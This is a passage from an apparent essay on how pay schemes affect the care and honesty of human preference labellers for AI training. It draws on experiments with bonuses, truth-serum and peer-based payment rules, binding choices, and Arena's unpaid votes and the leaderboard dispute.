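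Workers expect bonuses to increase their effort more than higher rates would. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, and 73.0% of respondents said that a bonus would make them put in more effort, while 49.3% said the same of higher ordinary pay. These answers are weak evidence about behaviour, since workers have an interest in saying that money helps. Their complaints are more informative. Some ignore bonuses from clients they don't know, because the client may pay late or not at all. One warned that extremely high rates make people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before other workers take them. In the model above, a worker who doubts that the client will pay assigns a low value to Pr(bonus | q), so a large promised bonus has the effect of a small one.

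### The price of a bonus and the price of more labels

A company can also reduce noise by buying more labels. *AlpacaFarm* planned to collect about 20,000 comparisons, which would cost $5,000 at $0.25 each. In the proofreading trial, a bonus equal to the base pay gave most of the available improvement. If 47% of labellers earned such a bonus, the bonuses would add $2,350 to the bill, enough to buy 9,400 more labels at the ordinary rate. If the bonus depended on easy golden questions, most labellers would pass and the bonuses would cost nearly twice as much.

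The coin-flip model gives a rough comparison between paying the bonus and buying more labels. Suppose careful people split 80:20 on a pair and the bonus cuts the share of random labels from 15% to 5%. This makes the ranking as certain as 37% more labels would, but the company could have bought 47% more with the same money. If the bonus instead cuts random labels from 40% to 15%, it does more for certainty than doubling the number of labels would, so it is clearly better value. For screened workers who are already fairly careful, a bonus of this size may not be worth paying just to reduce random noise.

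Buying more labels does not correct errors that labellers share. Even an expensive bonus is worth considering for such errors, but only if labellers can find the right answer by trying harder and the company's test detects when they have.

### Whether preference labelling is effort-responsive

Each of the four tasks in the trials by Ho and colleagues resembles some kind of comparison with a factual answer. Some pairs are like the easy handwriting task. One answer is plainly rude or empty and nearly everyone picks the other, so a bonus can improve accuracy very little. Other pairs are like proofreading or comparing pictures. Most people who skim will miss the error, but a labeller can find it by checking a sum, running a program or reading both answers to the end. A performance bonus is most likely to improve the labels on these pairs.

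Still other pairs are like the accented speech. A labeller with no medical training may read two answers about a drug interaction for ten minutes and still not know which is right. The student programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could earn more for correct verdicts but still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs. As AI models produce harder and more polished work, more comparisons will probably move from the second kind to this one. For these comparisons, a company gets more from hiring experts or giving labellers better tools than from raising the bonus.

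A single dataset can contain all of these types of pair, so a pilot should sort pairs by type before relating time to accuracy. It should also compare different labellers on the same pairs. Close decisions take longer and go wrong more often, so plotting accuracy against time across all pairs could make it look as if spending longer makes people less accurate.

Labels on matters of taste can't be scored for accuracy. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* points out that the studies in which higher pay improved quality all had an objective way to judge the work, which research on people's opinions usually lacks. Effort could still improve these labels. Someone who reads two poems to the end can better say which they prefer than someone who reads only the first line of each. A company could test this by randomly requiring some labellers to wait before choosing, then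 checking whether they repeat more of their choices a week later than the other labellers do. Like the consistency checks that Liu and colleagues propose, this test would miss people who always use the same shortcut.

*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of incentives in studies of people who make decisions with AI, suggests that bonuses can reward desirable behaviour as well as scores, and that researchers can use open-ended questions to judge performance on highly subjective decisions. A labeller might earn extra for explaining what she liked about the chosen answer. This would probably encourage closer reading, but explanations are poor proof of it. The people in Wu's experiment fluently justified choices they had not made, and a chatbot can write a convincing reason in seconds.

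Flat pay can also bias answers about taste if labellers fear rejection. Clients on Mechanical Turk sometimes reject answers because they differ from the majority. A worker who knows this is under the same pressure to conform as one paid for agreement, even if the client has promised no bonus and intends no penalty. Guaranteeing payment whatever she answers would remove that pressure, but the proofreading trial suggests that a guarantee can also make people less careful. The company could instead guarantee that no choice will be rejected for the opinion it expresses, but still allow rejection when there are signs that the worker didn't read the pair, such as an answer submitted faster than anyone could read it.

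## Experiments that tied pay to other people's answers

When pay depends on other people's answers, people can earn money by answering honestly or in several other ways, and it is hard to predict from theory which they will choose. Researchers have tested this by paying people based on others' answers, or by telling them they were being paid this way. In most of these experiments, answers were somewhat more accurate or honest, but in one that followed groups over many rounds, people were far less honest than under flat pay.

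### Fourteen schemes on one task

Shaw, Horton and Chen's 2011 trial on Mechanical Turk used a task close to labelling. Workers did content analysis, answering set questions about what some material contained, and the researchers knew the correct answers. They compared a control group with fourteen incentive schemes, which were social or psychological, financial, or mixed. The control group averaged 2.08 correct answers. Two schemes each added almost half a correct answer, an improvement of nearly a quarter, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work*. One used the Bayesian truth serum, and the other penalised workers for disagreeing with others. None of the purely social schemes had a significant effect.

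Testing fourteen schemes at once makes a false positive more likely. If none of them worked and each had a 5% chance of looking effective, at least one would look effective about 50% of the time. Both results remained significant after the researchers corrected for this, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Luck probably did inflate the gains, since the best two results out of fourteen tend to reflect good luck as well as a real effect. A few other schemes involving money had fairly large gains that were not significant after the correction, so the trial doesn't establish that the top two were better than those.

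The money alone probably explains little of the improvement. The bonus was 3 cents on top of 30, and Ho and colleagues found that a bonus of a similar proportion did not improve proofreading. Shaw and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that both schemes tied pay to thinking about how other workers would respond. A worker who wonders what others will say has a reason to reread the question. The instructions may also have helped. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules, Lehmann (2024) classes the truth-serum group as an example of the "intimidation method", in which researchers tell people that honesty pays best but don't explain the rule. Both successful schemes combined a small payment with a reason to think about other people, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

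### The trick-or-treat game

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, studied whether groups on peer-based pay settle on honesty. Nearly 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk played a simple game:

1. The computer picks one of two kinds of house with equal probability. One kind gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%. Otherwise they give out gummy bears.
2. Each player privately receives a candy from the chosen house.
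3. Each player claims to have one candy or the other.
4. Each player's reward depends on their own claim and on the other players' claims.

People played 20 or 30 rounds in fixed groups of three or four. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of one another's past claims. Each person earned $1 plus their average reward per round.

| Payment rule | Average reward if all are honest | Reward for uninformative claims | Games that settled on those claims | Games that settled on honesty |
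|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 if all claim M&M's | about 46% | about 5% |
| Three players, all matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 if all make the same claim | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Four players, full agreement pays less | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players and $0.90 for the fourth, if they split three to one | under 5% | none |
| Four players, full agreement pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 if all make the same claim | under 2% | none |

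The last two rules stopped most groups from settling on a shared false claim, but only 20% of players were honest in every round under the third rule and 16% under the fourth. Among another 411 people who played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, two thirds were honest in every round.

Comparing games exaggerates the difference, because a group counts as honest only if all its members are. Even if two thirds of players were honest, as under flat pay, only about 20% of four-player groups would count as honest. The gap is still very large when individual players are compared. Part of it may come from seeing other players' claims, which the flat-pay players could not do.

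Gao, Mao and colleagues made lying feel acceptable. They told players that nobody could check a claim, and avoided words such as "cheating". They showed the full table of rewards but didn't point out that honesty would pay if others were honest. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) objects that someone running a real survey would encourage honesty. That might have helped, but under the first rule, players in a group that all claimed M&M's each earned $0.59 more per round than players in an honest group.

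Honesty in this game also took no effort, whereas a labeller has to read two answers. The researchers suggest that peer-based pay may suit tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic play, but the experiment gives little support for this. The effort of reading would make flat-paid workers more careless, but it would also make a shared shortcut more tempting.

### Telling people that honesty pays

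*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) reported better results. In four experiments, people saw a list of brands, names and terms, a third of them invented, and said which ones they recognised. Anyone who claims to recognise an invented item is lying, careless or mistaken. The second experiment had 117 participants, and some in each pay group earned a further 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

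| Pay | Real items recognised | Invented items "recognised" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 25 cents per item | 58% | 24% |
| Flat pay, plus 25 cents per item claimed | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 54% | 13% |
| Truth serum, plus 25 cents per item claimed | 56% | 16% |

Participants in the truth-serum groups read that an MIT professor had invented a scoring method that rewards truthful answers, and that *Science* had published it. They never saw the formula, but after each item they saw how much each answer paid. In the first experiment, a similar message had a similar effect, and people in the truth-serum groups spent 14% longer on the survey, so they were probably more careful as well as more honest. Another comparison involved two groups who both earned extra for each item they claimed to recognise. People who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared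 with 21% for people in the truth-serum group.

To test whether the payments worked without the message, Weaver and Prelec gave 27 people the same survey with no mention of honesty. They claimed fewer invented items as they went on, and by the last quarter they did better than the earlier flat-pay group. However, the researchers used fixed payments taken from the second experiment, so honesty paid best however these 27 people answered. A group whose answers set its own payments might have learned something other than honesty. The researchers also calculated truth-serum scores for the people in the first experiment who had only been paid to exaggerate, and in that group claiming an invented item would have scored higher on average than denying it.

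The method did little to correct sincere mistakes. Under the truth serum, 54% of people still said they recognised the invented grammatical term "interjunction", and 43% a non-existent third *Sister Act* film. It would likewise do little to correct a labeller who sincerely believes a convincing false answer. The payments may also have made people doubt things they knew. The researchers counted "capacitance" as invented, although it is a real term in physics, and the truth serum cut the share who claimed to recognise it by 27 percentage points.

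Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, asked 3,854 workers on Mechanical Turk to flip a coin five times and paid them 1 cent for each head they reported. The control group reported 43% tails, when honest reports would average about 50%. The others read that an algorithm would measure how truthful they were and that the top third would earn an extra $0.50. They reported 47% tails, so the message removed more than half of the exaggeration. Extra control groups that were paid more but didn't see the message were no more honest. In a second experiment, with dice, displaying the scores beside each option did not make reports significantly more honest than the message alone did.

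The formula probably had little to do with this. The truth serum requires one person's answer to be evidence about other people's, which may be true of tastes but is not true of coin flips. Lehmann considers the experiment a poor test of such rules for much the same reason. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of an honesty-measuring algorithm could explain the gain in the groups that saw no scores.

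### Opinions with no answer key

Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to separate the parts of the method. They asked 706 people seven questions about matters such as torture, free choice and moral responsibility, and assigned them to four groups:

- The first group received flat pay.
- The second could also earn a £1 bonus for the "quality" of their answers.
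- The third received flat pay and predicted other people's answers alongside their own.
- The fourth received the full truth serum, with its predictions, its £1 bonus and the message about honesty.

An earlier study by Schoenegger found that the truth serum changed answers to four of these questions, but this time it did not significantly change any of them. The prediction task seemed to shift answers to one question, which would fit Shaw and colleagues' idea that thinking about others matters. But that test treated the flat-pay group's answers as exact, and tests that allowed for chance variation in both groups found no significant differences.

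The result does not rule out a useful effect on preference labels. Suppose careful people split 80:20 on a pair and the truth serum cuts random labels from 15% to 5%. Under the coin-flip model, the majority answer's share rises from 75.5% to 78.5%. Detecting that shift reliably would take about 3,100 labels in each group, but Schoenegger and Verheyen had only 170 to 185 people per group.

Even if the answers had changed, that would not have shown they were better. In a third experiment, Frank and colleagues let people choose their own reward for a quiz, from $0.10 to $1. When the truth-serum scores were visible, fewer people chose $1 and more chose $0.80. Frank and colleagues think this was probably an improvement, but people may have just followed the scores.

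John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists and found that truth-serum incentives raised the number who admitted to questionable practices, especially those that were harder to defend. Psychologists have a reason to hide such practices, so the extra admissions probably meant more honesty. If incentives change preference labels, the change is harder to interpret, because nobody knows in advance which of two chatbot answers careless labellers will favour.

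Lehmann describes an experiment in which Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic tested the truth serum without needing to know anyone's true answer. The truth serum did not change people's answers about their health and well-being. The researchers then repeated the survey with one answer already selected on the screen. People chose the preselected answer more often than before, but this effect was slightly weaker under the truth serum, which suggests that people answered a little more carefully.

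### Paying for effort through other people's answers

Two further experiments in Lehmann's review are closer to labelling in that good answers took work. Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. Some received flat pay, some were paid for accuracy, and some were paid for predicting what a separate team of expert forecasters would say. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the flat-pay group. They also spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. Nobody told the participants how the experts were paid, but as Lehmann notes, they may have assumed that the experts' forecasts were close to the truth. If so, the best way to match the experts was to look for the right answer.

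In the other experiment, by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, people guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the real one. They could do an extra, unpaid task to see a marble from the real box. People who earned money for correct guesses did the task most often, people on flat pay did it least often, and people whose pay depended on a bet about others' answers were in between. The researchers explained the payments in full and never told anyone that honesty was the best strategy, so this experiment is better evidence for the payment rule itself than the truth-serum experiments are.

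### Why the results differ

Repetition can make people more or less truthful because it helps them learn which answers earn the most, and that depends on the payment rule and on what the other participants are doing. Weaver and Prelec's participants answered 60 items with feedback, and some became more truthful along the way because truthful answers earned more. The candy players also learned from experience, but under two of the rules they learned that a shared false claim earned more than the truth.

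Contact between players makes a shared shortcut easier to find. The candy players kept the same partners and could see a pattern form. Some said afterwards that they settled on gummy bears because other players were more likely to have received them. People in the truth-serum surveys had no fixed partners to coordinate with. Contact can also support honesty when people know enough to recognise a lie. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) describes an experiment in India in which people reported which of their neighbours would make the best use of a cash grant. People distorted their reports when the reports could affect who received money. Letting others hear each report and paying small sums for agreement with the community helped remove the incentive to favour family and friends.

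People in the successful truth-serum experiments did not know the payment formula, while the candy players could see the whole payment table. Explaining a payment rule can backfire even when pay doesn't depend on other people's answers. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found error rates above 40% when they gave people clear information about a rule designed to reward accurate beliefs. Hiding the formula can also fail, because the claim that honesty pays best is true only if other people are honest too. Lehmann warns that people who discover this may stop trusting the instructions, and a contractor who labels for months has far more time to discover it than someone taking a single survey.

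It also matters whether a question has a true answer, because that gives careful people something to agree on. In content analysis, the majority will often be right, so a worker penalized for disagreeing has a reason to look for the correct answer, whereas on a question of taste she has a reason to guess what is popular. The incentive to be honest may also be weaker on questions of taste. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) calculated that, under one peer-based rule, honest people would tend to earn less for answering subjective questions about businesses than factual ones.

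### Testing peer-based pay on preference labels

No experiment since 2023 appears to have based people's pay for judging language model output on their peers' answers. In the closest one, Liu and colleagues based pay on golden questions instead. A 2023 study of online workers by Timko and colleagues, also in Lehmann's review, found that a peer-based payment rule slightly improved the quality of what workers reported about themselves.

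For pairs that differ in a checkable fact, a company could repeat Shaw and colleagues' trial with fewer schemes and larger bonuses. It would need one group to predict other people's answers for flat pay, so that it could separate the effect of predicting from the effect of the money. For pairs that are a matter of taste, a better test would build on Baillon and colleagues' use of a preselected answer. The company could randomly vary which answer appears first, or pad one with sentences that add nothing. If peer-based pay makes labellers more careful, these features should influence their choices less.

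The same trial should test for conformity, which could be mistaken for care. The company could first collect labels under flat pay and identify people with minority tastes, such as a consistent preference for short answers. It could then randomly move half of them to peer-based pay and have both halves label new pairs for several weeks. If only the half on peer-based pay drifts towards the majority, the payment rule is probably changing what people report, not how carefully they read.

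## Economics experiments on real and hypothetical choices

Unlike bonuses, deposits and peer-based pay, a stake in the outcome doesn't require anyone or anything to judge the label. A person who has to live with her choice has a reason to choose carefully even when nobody knows the right answer. Economists and market researchers have long compared such choices with hypothetical ones, in which people only say what they would do. They call the difference hypothetical bias. Their experiments mostly involve consumer goods and sums of money, so they apply to AI feedback only by analogy.

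### A rule for naming an honest price

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a mug is worth to someone. If the question is hypothetical, the person loses nothing by answering carelessly. If she must pay whatever price she names, she will name a low one to get a bargain. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) explains how the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, published in 1964, avoids both problems. The person states the most she would pay, then the researcher draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her stated maximum, she must buy the mug at the drawn price; otherwise she can't buy it.

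Say the mug is worth $6 to her and every price from $0 to $10 is equally likely.

- If she bids $6, she buys only at prices that suit her and gains $1.80 on average.
- If she bids $8, she also has to buy at prices between $6 and $8, where she pays more than the mug is worth to her. Her average gain falls to $1.60.
- If she bids $4, she misses the chance to buy at prices between $4 and $6, which would have left her better off. Her average gain is again $1.60.

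For any value v and bid b in this range, the average gain is

$$\frac{v^2}{20} - \frac{(b-v)^2}{20},$$

which is highest when b equals v. Her bid decides whether she buys but never what she pays, so she has nothing to gain by shading it.

The formula implies that a bid that is wrong by $1 costs her only 5 cents on average, which may be too small a loss to make her think carefully about her bid. The rule is also unfamiliar, and Cason and Plott reported in 2014 that people often misunderstand it.

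### The size of the gap

Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 115 comparisons from 77 studies of hypothetical and real willingness to pay for consumer goods and services. On average, people said they would pay 21% more than they really would. The hypothetical figure was lower than the real one in only 16 of the comparisons.

The gap varied with the product. Their model predicts that people asked directly what they would pay will overstate it by 9% for convenience goods and by 28% for specialty goods, which take more effort to find and assess. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviewed 159 comparisons in 50 papers and found a much larger gap, with hypothetical values 3.2 times as high as real ones on average. That review covered contingent valuation, a survey method often used for things without an ordinary shop price, such as health care or clean air, which people have little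 practice pricing.

The predicted overstatement for convenience goods is 9% in studies without practice and 33% in studies that let people practise with mock auctions before measuring their real willingness to pay. Perhaps people without practice bid too much when the money is real, which would make the overstatement look smaller than it is. Only 12 of the 115 comparisons included practice, so other features of those studies may explain the difference.

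The average gap matters less for preference labels than it seems to. If a labeller values answer A at $5 and answer B at $4, and overstates both by 21%, she still prefers A. Her ranking changes only if she overstates B by enough more than A. Suppose A is plain and worth $5 to her, while B is elaborate and worth $4.50. If she overstated A by 9%, like a convenience good, and B by 28%, like a specialty good, she would value A at $5.45 and B at $5.76, and choose B even though it is worth less to her. Nobody has shown that people overrate elaborate answers this way, but a real choice could correct this kind of error.

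Schmidt and Bijmolt found that hypothetical choices between products overstated people's values by about 10 percentage points more than naming a price did. Many marketing scholars had expected choices to be more accurate. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that people may make the first choice in a series almost at random and then stay consistent with it. A labeller who made comparisons this way would look reliable in a repeat test, although her labels would reflect an arbitrary first choice.

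### Product choices that people have to live with

Market researchers often use conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly between products that differ in features and price. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature is worth, much as a reward model learns scores from pairs of answers. In 2005 Ding, Grewal and Liechty proposed making one randomly selected choice binding. Since any choice might count, people have a reason to treat every choice as real. In a test with restaurant meals, the binding version was better at predicting choices the model had not seen.

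Later studies mostly had similar results. Schramm (2025), in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, combined 134 results from 34 articles with 12,980 participants. Giving choices real consequences raised the hit rate, the share of choices that a conjoint model predicts correctly, by a relative 12%, which would take a model from 50% to 56% correct. The gain was larger for durable goods and services, and it grew with the probability that participants would receive something.

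Some of this improvement may come from the similarity between the study and the test, if both take place in the same session with the same products. *Predicting new service adoption with conjoint analysis* (2016) used a harder test, comparing predictions with whether the same people had adopted a new service five months after its launch. Binding choices improved the predictions. So did dual response, a cheaper method in which people first choose between the options and then say whether they would really take the one they chose. Combining the two methods predicted adoption no better than using one, although it gave the most realistic estimates of willingness to pay.

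A company that collects preference labels could copy the cheaper method by asking each labeller, after she picks the better of two answers, whether she would actually use it. This would also record whether both answers were useless, which a simple comparison does not.

### Risk and waiting

Real stakes make less difference in some other experiments. A standard way to measure patience is to offer people a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021) compared paid and hypothetical versions of this choice in a laboratory in Spain, in the field in Nigeria and online, and found that the answers were mostly the same. A related study, *To pay or not to pay* (2021), measured attitudes to risk in Honduras, Nigeria and Spain using choices between lotteries, and also found little difference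 between paid and hypothetical versions.

These results may reflect how simple the questions are. Most people can tell whether they would rather have $10 today or $12 next month, and they have no obvious reason to lie about it. They can more easily overstate what they would pay for a mug, because they can answer without considering what else the money could buy. The amount of money also matters. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which people's choices about risk changed a great deal when the stakes became large.

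The time-preference study also tested paying only one participant in ten, a common way to save money. Brañas-Garza and colleagues concluded that hypothetical questions were a good substitute for paying everyone, but paying one in ten was not. Together with Schramm's finding about the probability of a payout, this is a reason to doubt that a company could make labels much better by acting on a tiny fraction of them.

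### A month's income for a right answer

Enke and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi to see whether much larger stakes improve judgement more than small ones. The students first answered two questions for flat pay, then two of a different kind for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income. The researchers assigned the bonus size at random by session. Because the bonus depended on accuracy, the experiment does not test what happens when people must live with a choice, but it does show how far a very large stake can improve their judgement.

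The tasks tested four classic sources of error, two of which the researchers presented in both an abstract and a more intuitive form. In the Cognitive Reflection Test, a tempting answer comes to mind at once but is wrong. In a base-rate question, people might learn that 1% of women have breast cancer, that a scan detects 80% of cases, and that 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. They then estimate how likely a woman with a positive scan is to have cancer. The answer is about 8%, and most people guess far higher. In the Wason selection task, people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule.

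| Task | Correct with a $1.30 bonus | Change with a $130 bonus | Extra time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | +10 points | 56 seconds |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | −3 points | 142 seconds |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | +8 points | 191 seconds |
| Card selection, abstract | 19% | −5 points | 52 seconds |
| Card selection, intuitive | 59% | +3 points | 29 seconds |

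The large bonus had no detectable effect on the fourth error, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Across all tasks, students spent 39% longer on each question for $130 than for $1.30, but only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The data rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points on the two abstract tasks, but the estimates for the two intuitive tasks are too imprecise to rule out gains of 14 to 18 points.

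Enke and colleagues also asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to forecast the results. On average, they predicted that raising the bonus from $1.30 to $130 would improve performance by about 25%, so even people who know this literature overestimated the effect.

This pattern fits the trials of performance bonuses, in which money helped on tasks where more effort improves performance. On some questions, a student can check a tempting answer and see that it fails, but three more minutes on the scan question won't teach her how to combine a base rate with a test result. Enke and colleagues say that such students lack the right way of looking at the problem. The students were also about as confident with the small bonus as with the large one, and people who are sure of a wrong answer have little reason to reconsider it. A labeller comparing two polished arguments may well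 be sure of a wrong answer too, whether she stands to gain a bonus or has to rely on the answer herself.

### An honest rule that encouraged false reports

Economists often use the binarized scoring rule to pay people for stating accurate probabilities. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that the rule backfired when they explained it to participants.

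In the experiment, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and participants knew the odds. They then reported the chance that the urn was red. Their report q set their chance of winning $8:

$$1 - (1-q)^2 \ \text{ if the urn was red}, \qquad 1 - q^2 \ \text{ if it was blue}.$$

If the true chance of red is π, averaging over the two urns gives an overall chance of winning of

$$1 - \pi(1-\pi) - (q-\pi)^2.$$

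As with the bid for the mug, the last term is a penalty that is zero only when the report is honest. Participants only had to repeat a number already on the screen.

Every participant read that honest reporting gave the best chance of winning. False reports made up 41.5% of the total when the screen also showed the chance of winning for each possible report, compared with 21.7% when it didn't. Most of the additional false reports erred towards 50%. In another group, people learned these chances gradually from feedback after each round, and false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

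It is easy to see what tempted them. Suppose the chance of red is 80%.

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Moving a report from 80% to 70% looks attractive because it adds 15 percentage points to the chance of winning in the bad case and takes only 5 from the chance in the good one. It lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, worth 8 cents. Some participants deliberately stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance whichever urn came up. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false reports to 32.5%, so confusion was part of the problem, but withholding the figures reduced them further. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson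 (2024) conclude that the most popular rules for eliciting beliefs discourage honest reports in practice.

The same thing could happen if a company paid labellers for accurate confidence ratings, such as "I am 80% sure that most experts would prefer A". If labellers who were 80% sure reported 70%, and the company trained on those figures, the score gap would fall from 1.39 to 0.85. Hiding the payment table would probably help only until labellers worked it out from their pay.

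### Paying for facts and asking about tastes

Payment can change answers when people know more than they admit. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats often give different answers to factual questions about politics, such as whether the deficit rose under a particular president. In 2015, Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber tested whether partisans believed their answers or gave them to support their party. Small payments for correct answers, and for answering "don't know", sharply reduced the gap between the parties.

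A few cents can be enough when people only have to stop giving an answer they doubt, as was probably the case for many of the partisans. The Nairobi results, where a month's income changed little, seem to conflict with this, but the students there had to work out an answer.

The method requires an answer key, so it does not carry over directly to tastes. Yet labellers may do something similar to cheering. A labeller asked which of two answers is better might pick the long one with careful caveats because it seems respectable, even though she would use the short one. Paying for accuracy cannot reveal this, because only she knows which one she would use. If she had to use the answer she picked, she would have a reason to choose honestly.

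### Letting labellers keep the answer they choose

The rule "you get the one you pick" needs almost no explanation compared with a scoring rule or a random price. A person who prefers A gets A by choosing it, and she can't avoid the choice by picking a middle option. A chatbot user who votes on answers to her own question is already in roughly this position.

Giving a labeller the AI answer she chose adds little, unlike giving her a mug she chose, because she has already read both answers. For her choice to have consequences, it must affect what she receives or does next. For example, the conversation might continue only from the reply she chooses, or she might see two outlines and receive the finished report for only the one she picks. With code, she might have to build the next part of her project on the version she picks.

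Even then, the stake works only if the difference between the answers matters enough to the labeller. Suppose again that careful reading costs her $0.10 in effort, and that it always reveals which answer suits her better. If she would otherwise flip a coin, reading raises her chance of getting the better answer from 50% to 100%, so it is worth the effort if that answer is worth at least $0.20 more to her. If the company acts on only one choice in ten, the difference has to be at least $2, and at one in a hundred it has to be at least $20. A stranger paid to judge somebody else's question gains nothing from the better answer, so she doesn't have this reason to read carefully.

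A company could also let people spend credits, which would measure how strongly they prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer. A user might start with a draft from model A and state the most credits she would pay to switch to model B's, with the price drawn at random. This is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, so it would have the same small penalties for error and lead to the same misunderstandings. Unlike simple choices, which count every user equally, it would also give more weight to people with credits to spare. A bid of 50 credits from a heavy corporate user may express a weaker preference than a bid of 5 from a student who has 10 left.

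No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether people had to use the AI answer they picked. A company could run one at little cost. Each participant would bring a real task and compare two drafts. Half would have to continue with the draft they chose, while the other half would know in advance that they would receive one at random. A week later, the company could show participants both drafts again and ask which had turned out more useful. For tasks such as programming, it could also test whether each draft worked. The stake would have made the labels more informative if the first group's choices predicted these results better, but not if that group only took longer to choose, as the students in Nairobi did.

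Even a careful, honest choice of this kind shows only what the chooser wants at the time. Someone worried about a symptom may prefer a reassuring answer to one that would have sent her to a doctor. Asking her again later can reveal some of these mistakes, because by then she may know which answer was right. Asking again does not help when the harm falls on other people. A user who wants a persuasive complaint against a neighbour may choose the version with a false accusation, use it, and remain satisfied. To learn that this version is worse, the company needs a label from someone who does not benefit from it.

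## Unpaid votes, paid users and contractors in practice

Companies mostly collect preference labels from unpaid visitors, users who earn small rewards, or contractors who label as a job. Each arrangement attracts different people and allows different checks, and none is an experiment, so the results show how the whole arrangement worked but provide much less evidence about the effect of pay.

### Arena's unpaid votes

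Arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and became the best-known public ranking of language models. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The site then reveals the names and, according to Contrary Research, excludes any later votes from its rankings. This stops people from voting for a brand, but they can still vote without reading the answers.

Voters can use the models for free and try new ones. Sacra's *Free user votes replace paid raters* describes the business as turning curiosity about models into a steady supply of comparisons, with no contractors to pay. Voters have a mild stake in the outcome if they need the answer, but none if they are testing the models with a riddle. Volunteers can also have other motives. Those who wrote and ranked conversations for OpenAssistant, an open-source project, were helping to build a chatbot that anyone could use.

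Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, on the scale that chess uses for its Elo ratings. As *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains, a 400-point gap means odds of about ten to one, so the probability that model A beats model B is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

A 100-point gap means that A wins 64% of the time.

In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Arena's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, compared voters' choices with experts' judgments on pairs of answers from GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model. The experts judged the pairs with the help of a search engine. Voters agreed with an expert 72% to 83% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The founders attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors.

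At the midpoints of those ranges, the coin-flip model implies that about a fifth of the votes were random. That is somewhat above the 5% to 15% that seemed reasonable for paid and screened workers, although the estimate is rough and counts missing knowledge as carelessness. Random votes at this rate would do little harm to the ranking. If 80% of careful voters prefer one model to another, making a fifth of the votes random shrinks the gap between the models from 241 points to 182. The order stays the same, and a popular site has enough votes to detect the smaller gap. The harm is greater for a developer who trains a reward model on the same votes, because each request is different and usually gets only one vote.

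Errors that voters share can change how models rank. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) summarises the criticism that votes on Arena and similar sites reward answers that seem helpful but do little to ensure that they are factually correct, honest and safe.

### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known critique of Arena, examined about 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Little of its criticism concerns careless voters. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and had asked the site why one of them appeared so rarely.

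"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. The site also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. Models from Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Arena had quietly retired 205 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirements can distort the scores, because the Bradley-Terry formula compares two models partly through the opponents they have both faced.

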